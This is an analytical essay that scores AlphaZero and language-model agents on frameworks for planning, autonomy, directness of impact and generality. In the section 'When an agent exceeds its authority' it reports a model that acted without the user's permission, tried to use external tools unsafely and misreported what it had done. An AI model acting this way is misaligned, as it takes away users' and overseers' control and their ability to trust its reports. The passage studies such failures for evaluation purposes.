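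On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the earlier figure of 12 hours would grow to a 40-hour week in a little over six months, so the two figures are consistent. A 40-hour week is also well above the 24 hours that Cotra predicted in January for the end of the year.

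The exact values are much less certain than the trend. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and said the choice of tasks alone often makes the values uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The November version added longer tasks. But changing the test set need not change the results much. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set in January, most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

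The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

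### Whether a long horizon requires planning

An agent needs some planning to finish a week-long software project, since early decisions about structure constrain later work. But an agent can become able to complete longer tasks without planning further ahead.

If a single mistake ruins a task, an agent that never looks beyond its next step and gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. Halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles this to 138 steps without any planning. Real agents can also correct mistakes, which lengthens the horizon further. Prior knowledge lengthens it too, because a person may spend hours learning an unfamiliar programming library that the model's training already covered.

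The time horizon therefore measures how long a piece of connected work an agent can complete, which requires other abilities besides planning. Of the two parts of Chan and colleagues' definition, it is better evidence for making decisions that depend on one another than for long-range prediction.

Long-term planning also involves memory, which Lassiter and Bent place under temporal coherence. An agent might make an excellent plan and forget it halfway through. AlphaZero hardly needs this kind of memory, because the position and a short history of the game contain almost everything relevant to the next move.

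METR's November tests included some open-ended tasks on which models did badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These look like failures of judgment more than of planning. A model could plan an evaluation perfectly and still choose something that isn't worth measuring. But the two get harder to separate as projects get longer, because poor judgment in the first choices limits how good the rest of the plan can be. Newsroom America also gives a likely reason for the gap, which is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. AlphaZero didn't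 have this problem, because every training game ended in a clear result within seconds or minutes.

Agents losing track of their goals is a separate weakness, and the experiment in which models continued another agent's goal drift is better evidence of it. Those models are well behind the best current ones, so the experiment shows how planning can break down but not how often it does today.

### What 10,000 agents show about one

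The largest published feat of this kind is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which OpenAI published in September 2026. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that a team of about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

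If every agent ran the whole time, the total comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century. We can infer very little from this total about how far ahead any one agent planned. It would be the same whether each agent pursued its own approach for 88 hours or spent twenty minutes at a time on small steps and passed the results on. Many agents could also have tried different ideas in parallel until one worked, which resembles AlphaZero's search across many lines more than a single long plan.

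The result supports a high planning score for the *team*, since a long proof consists of interdependent steps that a person or a system has to put together. But the origin of the overall strategy is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. A scorer assessing a single agent should use that agent's own time horizon rather than 88 hours or a century.

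### Units that do not convert

No exchange rate connects moves ahead, steps carried out and hours of human work.

AlphaZero's chess ability is hard to express in human hours. METR's method needs people who can do the task, and no human can beat Stockfish in a match. An easier task, such as beating a strong amateur, does have human times, but they depend on the game's time limit, not on how hard the planning is. People play the same game in ten minutes as blitz, in several hours at a tournament, or over months by correspondence. AlphaZero would win in all three formats, so its "horizon" would range from minutes to months with no change in the program.

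Converting a coding agent's steps into chess half-moves is also difficult. A half-move is always one turn by one player, but a single step by a coding agent might read a short file or start an experiment that runs overnight. Comparing agents by their number of steps would also be unfair. MuZero's 27,000 decisions in an Atari game would probably put it ahead of most coding agents, although nearly all of those decisions needed little or no planning.

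The time a task takes humans is an uneven scale of its difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent with twice the horizon of another can handle longer tasks, but it does not necessarily plan twice as well.

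### Which system scores higher

The scores below compare AlphaZero's chess program, including its search, with a strong language-model agent of late 2026.

| Measure | AlphaZero playing chess | Language-model agent | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Explicit lookahead before each action | Very high, with millions of positions per move | Much lower, limited to the options it reasons through | AlphaZero |
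| Long-range prediction | High, from the first move to the result | Wide-ranging but less reliable | No clear order |
| Steps carried out | About 100 in a long game | Varies with the task | Depends on the task |
| Human work per task | A few hours at most, if the unit applies | About a working week, with wide uncertainty | Language-model agent |

AlphaZero scores higher than the language-model agent if planning means comparing possible futures before acting, but lower if it means completing long pieces of connected work. The "and/or" in Chan and colleagues' definition allows both readings, so either ranking is consistent with it.

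The ranking can also change over time, even when the unit stays the same. If a scorer counts a tournament chess game as about four hours of human work, AlphaZero was ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up, with a horizon of about five hours, and later models are well ahead. AlphaZero's score cannot rise in the same way, because a chess game ends after a few hours however well the program plays.

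The choice of measure should depend on the purpose of the scoring. A regulator concerned with what a system could accomplish over days without anyone noticing a problem should use human work, and score supervision separately under autonomy. A researcher who wants to know whether a system chooses actions by working out their consequences should use lookahead. Anyone without such a purpose should record both measures separately, because an average of moves and hours would be meaningless.

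## Scoring autonomy and directness of impact

A system's planning score is weak evidence of how autonomous it is or how directly it affects the world. An agent that can finish a week's work may still need someone's permission for every step, and a program that runs unattended for days may affect only a simulated board.

Autonomy is the harder of the two to score, because the published scales use the word for four different properties:

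- *Starting without a prompt.* Dung requires this for minimal autonomy, and the Autonomous Agency Scale by Presgraves includes a test for it.
- *Running without supervision.* Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade this from A.0 to A.5. Shavit and colleagues' independent execution is similar.
- *The role left to the user.* Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five roles, from operator to observer.
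- *Relying on its own learning.* Dung requires this for high autonomy, following Russell and Norvig's textbook.

| Meaning of autonomy | AlphaZero in a chess match | Language-model agent at work |
|---|---|---|
| Starting without a prompt | No | Only on a schedule or after an outside event |
| Running without supervision | A.4 for choosing moves, A.3 for a whole tournament | A.3 or A.4, depending on permissions |
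| Role left to the user | Observer | Any of the five roles, depending on settings |
| Relying on its own learning | Very high | Moderate to high |

### Starting without a prompt

A television lacks even minimal autonomy by Dung's test because it does nothing until someone switches it on. Dung counts video-game agents as minimally autonomous because they act continuously in a virtual world without explicit prompting. MuZero fits this description when it plays Atari, since the game keeps running and the program keeps choosing actions.

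AlphaZero fits the autonomy scale less well. It searches on its turn, plays a move and waits, so the opponent's move works much like a prompt. The move could also be treated as an event in the environment, but so could a failed test, and a coding agent can respond to dozens of those after a single message from its user. It is fairest to give both systems the same score, since each needs someone to start it and then continues until the task is over.

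The Autonomous Agency Scale, which runs from 0 (dormant) to 5 (sovereign), separately rates systems during idle periods, when nobody is using them. An idle system gets level 1 if it only stores or displays material for the user to pick up, level 2 if it carries out scheduled work, and level 3 if it responds to an outside event in a way that fits the context. To reach level 4, it must pass the *idle-gap test* by staying active without any of these triggers, through activity that comes from its internal state. The table gives each system's averages across the scale's seven dimensions.

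| System | Average while engaged | Average while idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The three task agents (Hermes, Manus and Claude Code) differ much more while idle than while engaged. Hermes did best because it works on improving itself at night, but that work starts on a schedule, so Hermes still failed the idle-gap test.

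Only Airi passed, and its builder, Presgraves, was the sole rater. Presgraves based Airi's rating on about eleven months of direct use, but gave the other five systems provisional scores based largely on public documentation. Airi runs on a timer, and Presgraves argues that a timer does not count as a schedule if it only gives the program computing time and the program's internal state determines what it does. A rater who rejected that distinction would cap the affected idle scores at level 2.

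AlphaZero fails the idle-gap test because it does nothing between games. But during self-play training, it plays one game after another for hours with no prompts or outside events. The training loop only starts each new game. The network's current parameters determine the moves, so nobody could predict them from the loop alone. This looks like self-direction by Presgraves's argument about timers.

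Training still doesn't count, because the test applies only when no user-started task is under way, and a training run is a user-started task. But someone had to start Airi too, so the result depends on whether a program that someone starts once and leaves running is carrying out a task, which is unclear under the definition.

Scheduled activity is weak evidence of autonomy. A short script that starts a game every day at noon would arguably raise AlphaZero's idle score to level 2 in some dimensions without changing how it plays.

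### Running without supervision

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, which follow those for self-driving cars, the *principal* is the person or group that the system acts for.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A.0 | Acts only as the principal dictates |
| A.1 | Carries out a single task automatically, with direct oversight of everything else |
| A.2 | Carries out a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over at any time |
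| A.3 | Performs most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions |
| A.4 | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
| A.5 | Performs all tasks without oversight or control |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at A.3 because its games need human operators, but the description of A.4 seems to fit better. The critical decisions in a game of Go are the moves, and AlphaGo chooses those without human input. The program does everything itself as long as the game runs normally. They give A.4 to a Waymo self-driving car that may ask remote staff for help in unusual situations, and AlphaGo's operators have a similar role.

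Even A.1 fits in a way, because playing Go is a single automated task. The levels conflict because they combine how many tasks a system automates with how closely people oversee it. In a car, the two tend to change together, since the driver has less to supervise as the car takes over steering, braking and navigation. A game program can automate one task completely and nothing else. Its narrowness already lowers its generality score, so it should not lower its autonomy score too.

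An autonomy score should apply to the task in the scoring record. AlphaZero belongs at A.4 if the task is to win one game against Stockfish, but A.3 is reasonable if the task is to take part in a tournament, because people have to handle the arrangements.

A coding agent likewise belongs at A.3 if its user has to choose between possible designs partway through, and at A.4 if it does all the work and involves a person only when something goes wrong. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3, the same level as AlphaGo.

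AlphaZero comes closest to full autonomy (A.5) during self-play, when nobody oversees individual games. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider this level undesirable unless a system is well aligned, has very limited capabilities and cannot affect anything outside a contained environment. Self-play is one of the few cases where full autonomy causes little concern, because the program can only make legal moves in games against itself.

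Independent execution also depends on reliability. Within chess, AlphaZero scores close to the maximum because it beat Stockfish without human help in choosing moves. A language-model agent's score depends on the task, because its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent also faces obstacles that never occur in chess, such as a missing password or an unclear request.

### The role left to the user

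Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user. They illustrate their levels with one agent that has the same model, tools and request at each level. The request is to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports on request |
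| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and regularly asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone but asks for passwords and for approval of important actions |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice because the agent is equally capable at every level of autonomy. A weak agent can also be highly autonomous. One of their examples is an agent that can only use a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing large numbers of calculations without supervision.

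During a match, AlphaZero is at L5, the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here means the operators, not the opponent. The operators can only watch the game or stop the program, and cannot suggest moves. AlphaZero therefore stays at L5 even if a scorer counts the operators' other duties and gives it A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

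Feng and colleagues doubt that L5 is worth the risk in most cases, but say it may be justified in a closed environment. A language-model agent's level depends on its settings, and Staufer and colleagues found one product that ranged from L1 to L5. Presgraves criticizes the framework for reducing autonomy to how developers design an interface for particular tasks. This is a limitation if autonomy means sustained self-direction, but someone deciding how much supervision an agent needs has to know exactly what its user can do.

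Feng and colleagues also propose measuring the level with an *assisted evaluation*. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and gets L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate on all of them. If it falls short, a person approves or rejects its actions, then gives advice as well, and becomes more involved in each round until the agent succeeds. The least involvement the agent needs to succeed determines its level.

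If success meant not losing to Stockfish, AlphaZero would get L5 in the first round. But assisted evaluation measures how much help an agent needs, while the definition concerns how much user involvement its designers intended. A shopping agent might pass every test without help and still have to ask the customer before each purchase in deployment. Assisted evaluation is therefore good evidence of capability, but a deployment score has to come from records of use.

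### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the largest published set of such records. It covers late 2025 and early 2026 and draws on sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers built on Claude.

The median uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile duration rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, though it has fallen somewhat since. The rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that greater model ability was not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the tool more and given it more ambitious work.

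Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted it more often as they gained experience, with the share of interrupted stretches of work rising from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic attributes these changes to users moving from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

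Automatic approval alone is therefore a poor measure of autonomy. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), which is closer to a consultant's role than an observer's. Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access.

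A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls by customers' agents. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

These percentages are estimates, because Claude classified the tool calls and Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the work later. Long tasks with many tool calls also count more than short ones. The figures describe how people used earlier models, and current models may get more freedom.

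Developers can supervise agents too. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists universal monitoring of the model's full records of work, including its written reasoning. Feng and colleagues' levels describe only the user's role, so an agent could be at L5 while its developer monitors everything it does.

### When an agent exceeds its authority

Permissions show how much autonomy people intend an agent to have, but the agent may not keep to them. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing difficult tasks from start to finish unaided. But it sometimes acted without asking the user for permission, and at times it tried to use external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.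 It was also less honest than its predecessor, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done.

A model that skips a required approval is difficult to score. It shows more autonomy under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, because it escapes external control, but its level stays the same under Feng and colleagues' definition, because the designers intended it to ask and skipping the approval is a failure to follow the design. If the design specifies L4 and the model sometimes behaves as if it were at L5, the scorecard should record both levels.

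The *autonomy certificates* that Feng and colleagues propose would reveal this discrepancy. A developer would have to show an outside body that an agent operates at a certain level and no higher, and that body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate. An agent with GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults should fail a test for L4, even if it completes its tasks well.

The dishonesty also matters for scoring. An observer relies on records of what the agent has done, and an approver relies on an accurate description of what it is about to do. If either is false, the user has less control than the settings suggest. Evaluators should therefore check tool calls and changed files directly instead of relying on the agent's summary.

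AlphaZero has no comparable problem, because the surrounding program gives it only legal moves to choose from. This restriction comes from its environment, so it is not evidence that AlphaZero would stay within a limit it could break.

### Learning instead of built-in knowledge

Russell and Norvig say that an agent "lacks autonomy" to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. Dung agrees that a system whose behavior is mostly built in remains partly under its designer's control. A highly autonomous system must be able to develop behavior and goals that its designers did not deliberately give it. Dung's example is a cat, which behaves in varied ways and acquires new preferences during its life.

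The game programs are easy to rank on this measure. Deep Blue scores lowest because people wrote its evaluation function by hand. AlphaGo comes next because it learned partly from human games, followed by AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, and MuZero, which started without them. AlphaZero may also have developed new goals in Dung's minimal sense. For example, its designers didn't give it the goal of controlling the center of the board, but an observer might find it useful to describe its play as pursuing that goal.

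Language models are harder to score on autonomy. Their designers did not write down most of what the models know, so on a literal reading of Russell and Norvig, the models also rely heavily on learning. But that knowledge came from human writing, developers then trained the models to prefer certain kinds of answer, and a scaffold may add pages of instructions about how to behave. If the measure is meant to show how far people have shaped a system's behavior, AlphaZero should score higher on autonomy than a language model.

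Neither system changes its parameters while it works, so these scores reflect where its behavior came from, not whether it is still learning. Dung also requires a system to have minimal autonomy before it can have high autonomy. A scorer who decides that AlphaZero cannot start by itself must therefore also deny it high autonomy, however much it has learned.

### Directness of impact

Chan and colleagues consider directness of impact the closest of their four characteristics to autonomy, though autonomy overlaps with the other three as well. Their definition concerns effects on the world without a human in between. It can refer either to the share of a system's effects that bypass people or to the size of those effects. AlphaZero scores very high by share, because each move changes the board directly, but very low by size, because nothing outside the game changes. A chatbot that gives medical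 advice to millions of people could get the reverse result, since its effects may be large but nearly all depend on someone deciding to follow the advice.

Dung grades a system's *efficacy* by both its autonomy and the directness of its impact. A system that only supplies information for a person to act on, such as a bare language model, has no efficacy. A system has low efficacy if it controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises and corrects it. High efficacy requires acting successfully on the physical world without human help or monitoring. Dung gives video-game agents low efficacy because their environment is only virtual, and AlphaZero belongs in the same category.

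A language-model agent whose tool use is supervised also has low efficacy by these grades. An unsupervised agent's grade is unclear because it acts on real accounts and files but does not handle physical objects.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate the two ideas in a matrix. In the version below, rows describe the kind of environment and columns describe how much control a system has within it. A *simulated* environment has strict boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a *mediated* environment, the system affects the outside world only through people. In a *physical* environment, it acts on material objects without human help.

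| Environment | No control, only observation | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Once a system has some control, the score rises by one level with each step down or to the right. A system can therefore score E.3 for total control of a simulation or for slight control of a machine in a factory.

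### AlphaGo in the matrix

AlphaGo's environment is simulated, so its score depends on how much control it has. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider that control constrained, which gives E.1. AlphaGo can only make legal moves, it cannot change the rules, and its effects end with the game. But they also say it has complete mastery within Go. If the environment is a single game and control means determining the result, AlphaGo's control is close to comprehensive and its score is E.3.

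Their suggested measure of control, *empowerment*, does not resolve this. It describes how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent observes later. They score it from 0 to 1, with values below 0.33 counting as constrained and values of 0.67 or higher as comprehensive. But researchers normally measure empowerment in bits (one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question), and the result can exceed 1, so a scorer has to divide it by some maximum.

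On an empty Go board, the program can place its first stone on any of 361 points, and it can still see where that stone is after its opponent replies. The choice therefore carries log₂ 361, or about 8.5 bits. If the maximum is the most information that one choice among 361 points can carry, empowerment is 8.5/8.5 = 1, which is comprehensive. If the maximum is the information needed to describe any arrangement of black stones, white stones and empty points, it is 361 × log₂ 3, or about 572 bits, and empowerment is only about 0.015, which is constrained. Measuring empowerment over several moves would raise the second score, but the opponent would still place half the stones.

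E.1 is the better score for AlphaGo for most purposes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend the matrix to indicate potential impact and risk, and E.3 would put AlphaGo level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet using tools, which can affect people's real files and accounts. Giving AlphaGo the higher score would also mean treating skill as control, since AlphaGo chooses better moves than a beginner but has the same moves available. Comprehensive control of a simulation would suit a system that could also rewrite the simulation's rules. The same reasoning gives AlphaZero E.1 in chess.

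### An agent with online accounts

None of the three kinds of environment fits a language-model agent that can use its owner's accounts. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model booked a tennis court while handling other tasks. If such an agent makes a real booking, the environment is not simulated, because other players can no longer book that slot. It is not mediated, because the agent can complete the booking without a person passing it on. It is also not physical in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense, because the agent never touches a material object.

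An agent that can only book courts has constrained control, so it scores E.1, E.2 or E.3 depending on the environment. One that can also send email, delete files and pay bills has at least intermediate control, so it scores E.2, E.3 or E.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at E.3. They treated its environment as mainly mediated but acknowledged that it could also act more directly through other software.

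Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments by whether changes last, whether anyone can reverse them and what they mean for others, and a scorer can use the same criteria to choose an environment. By these criteria, a bank account is more like the physical world than a board game, because a payment lasts, may be impossible to recover and leaves someone with less money. An agent that can pay bills without approval should therefore get E.4, while the court-booking agent could get E.2 or E.3, because its owner can usually cancel. A separate row for live digital environments would be clearer, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the matrix may need further dimensions, such as speed, scale and reversibility.

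Irreversible actions appear to be rare in practice. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is not a reason to lower an agent's efficacy score, because the matrix measures what a system could do, and an agent whose actions are mostly harmless could still make a serious payment error.

Approval rules also affect both axes. If the owner has to confirm every payment, the agent's autonomy falls, and its impact becomes mediated because a person makes the final decision. An agent with intermediate control then drops from E.4 to E.3. Because one setting can lower both scores, a scorer should not treat the drops as independent evidence that the agent is less agentic.

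## Scoring generality and adaptability

A self-driving car can score A.4 for autonomy and E.4 for efficacy although it can only drive. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that limit on a separate axis, *generality*, the breadth of tasks and domains in which a system works well. Shavit and colleagues have a separate component for *adaptability*, which is how well a system copes with the unexpected. A system can have one without the other. A hotel receptionist who speaks six languages can serve more guests than one who speaks two, but may cope less well when the booking system crashes.

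### Levels of generality

| Level | What the system can do | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | Performs no task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | Masters one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer its abilities even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Masters a set of closely related tasks with a common structure and type of objective, such as board games | Waymo self-driving car |
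| G.3 | Operates successfully in several domains that need different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Operates successfully in most domains of human cognitive work | None |
| G.5 | Performs every human cognitive task | None |

The standard of performance drops partway up this table. AlphaGo's mastery of Go means beating the best human players, whereas G.3 requires only that a system operate successfully. ChatGPT-3.5 worked in many domains but was not the best at any of them. If AlphaGo's standard applied at every level, ChatGPT-3.5 might not even reach G.1.

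Shavit and colleagues cover breadth partly through environmental complexity. Their example compares a program that plays only chess with one that plays every board game expertly, and AlphaZero's chess program matches the narrower one. Its environment is also simple by their other criteria, since it involves one domain, two players and no external tools. The example assumes expert play, so it does not cover a language model that plays every board game at an amateur level.

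### One general agent or three narrow ones

The papers that introduced the game agents report these match results.

| Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European Go champion | Won 5–0 |
| AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players | Won 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee | Won 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (chess, 2017) | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
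| AlphaZero (shogi, 2017) | Elmo, a champion shogi program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero (Go, 2017) | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| AlphaZero (chess, 2018) | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari games, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and a professional human games tester scores 100%. MuZero's median score was about 2,000%, but it earned no points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to explore for a long time before earning any.

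AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, so no single trained program achieved all of its results. The case for calling it one general agent is that it used the same method for each game, much as one person can learn chess, shogi and Go in turn. But that person can still play chess after learning Go, whereas AlphaZero's Go network has no way to represent a knight in its input.

A developer could package the three networks with a small program that recognizes the board and loads the right one. The package would play all three games superbly and arguably meet the description of G.2, although the developer had not improved any of the networks. A fourth game, such as checkers, would distinguish the package from a general player, because the package could not play it at all. The AlphaZero algorithm could probably learn checkers, given the rules and enough computing time. A language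 model could start playing immediately, perhaps badly, because it has learned from text about the game.

The chess program belongs at G.1 and the AlphaZero algorithm at G.2. The MuZero algorithm is harder to place, but G.2 is the safer choice because every task is a game with fixed rules and a score, and none involves language. Reacting to a moving screen and searching a Go position may need different cognitive abilities, which would support G.3. Each trained MuZero network plays only one game, so it stays at G.1.

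### Separating breadth from skill

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) scores performance and breadth separately, on a grid with six levels of performance and two of breadth, *narrow* and *general*. The grid is meant to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Its examples date from September 2023.

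| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Computing with people doing part of the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
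| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would leave out anyone who cannot write English. A general system's level depends on how well it does on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programs, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall because it was weaker at most other tasks.

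The grid shows that AlphaZero is far more skilled and ChatGPT far broader. But it has only two columns for generality, so a chess network and an algorithm that learned three board games and 57 video games would both count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on the grid but treat generality as a matter of degree.

Language-model agents have improved a great deal since 2023. The evidence on the other axes covers software projects that take a person about a week, customer service at a simulated bank, online bookings and, for a large team of agents, a famous problem in mathematics. This comfortably supports G.3. Whether the strongest agents have reached G.4 depends on how they perform across most domains of human cognitive work, and a few impressive examples are not enough to establish that. Models have also done badly at some open-ended work, such as designing AI evaluations that METR's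 staff would find useful.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to *Position*, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It criticizes existing benchmarks for covering only part of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. These gaps make it hard to confirm G.4, or to say which of the higher general levels on Morris and colleagues' grid an agent has reached. A scorer should record G.3 as secure and G.4 as plausible for the strongest agents.

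### Three games, three rankings

Games are a small but well-controlled test of breadth. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models available in February 2026 against one another at chess, poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, eight players talk and vote to find the two who are secretly werewolves. None of the models had extra training or outside tools.

The table gives results for some of the models. Chess ratings use an internal scale on which the weakest model scores 0. Poker results are the average winnings per 100 hands, in units of the big blind (a compulsory bet).

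| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player but lost money at poker, while Claude Opus 4.5 was near the bottom at chess but made a profit at poker. The two Gemini models also led at Werewolf, where GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Most models played 180,000 poker hands, so luck with the cards cannot explain the main differences in poker results.

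All of these models could play all three games, which no AlphaZero network could do. But the results give reason not to infer a language model's skill in one domain from its skill in another. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that strategic play has several components, and they have not yet combined the results into a single rating.

### Language models at chess

Chess is the most useful basis for comparison because both kinds of system play it under the same rules. In Game Arena, a model receives the current position and all earlier moves as text, but no list of legal moves, and must reply with one move. If its move is illegal, it learns only that the move is invalid, and after four failed attempts it loses the game. Each pair of models played 40 games, with each model playing White in half.

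Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1,089 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.5, so by the standard formula it should score about 99.8% in games between them. The scale sets the weakest model at zero, so the ratings do not show how either model would do against a person.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) provides that comparison and estimates the models' ratings on the blitz scale of Lichess, a chess website.

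| Player | Estimated Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| QUEEN, a language model trained for chess | 2697 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore a strong amateur. It is 529 rating points below the median grandmaster, so it should score about one point in every 22 games against one. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 may well be better, but AlphaZero beat Stockfish, which no grandmaster can do. When Google launched Game Arena in 2025, it wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that specialized engines and AlphaZero "would beat every frontier model without a doubt".

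The best engines have improved since AlphaZero's matches. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3444 in April. Those figures come from a rating list for computer programs, so the difference between them and a model's Lichess rating is meaningless.

General language models have reached this standard only recently. *ChessArena* covers 13 models and more than 800 games. None of the models beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a much older model that predicted the next move without reasoning in words, had an estimated rating of around 1700. Skill at chess has therefore not always followed general ability, which is another reason not to treat one game as a measure of breadth.

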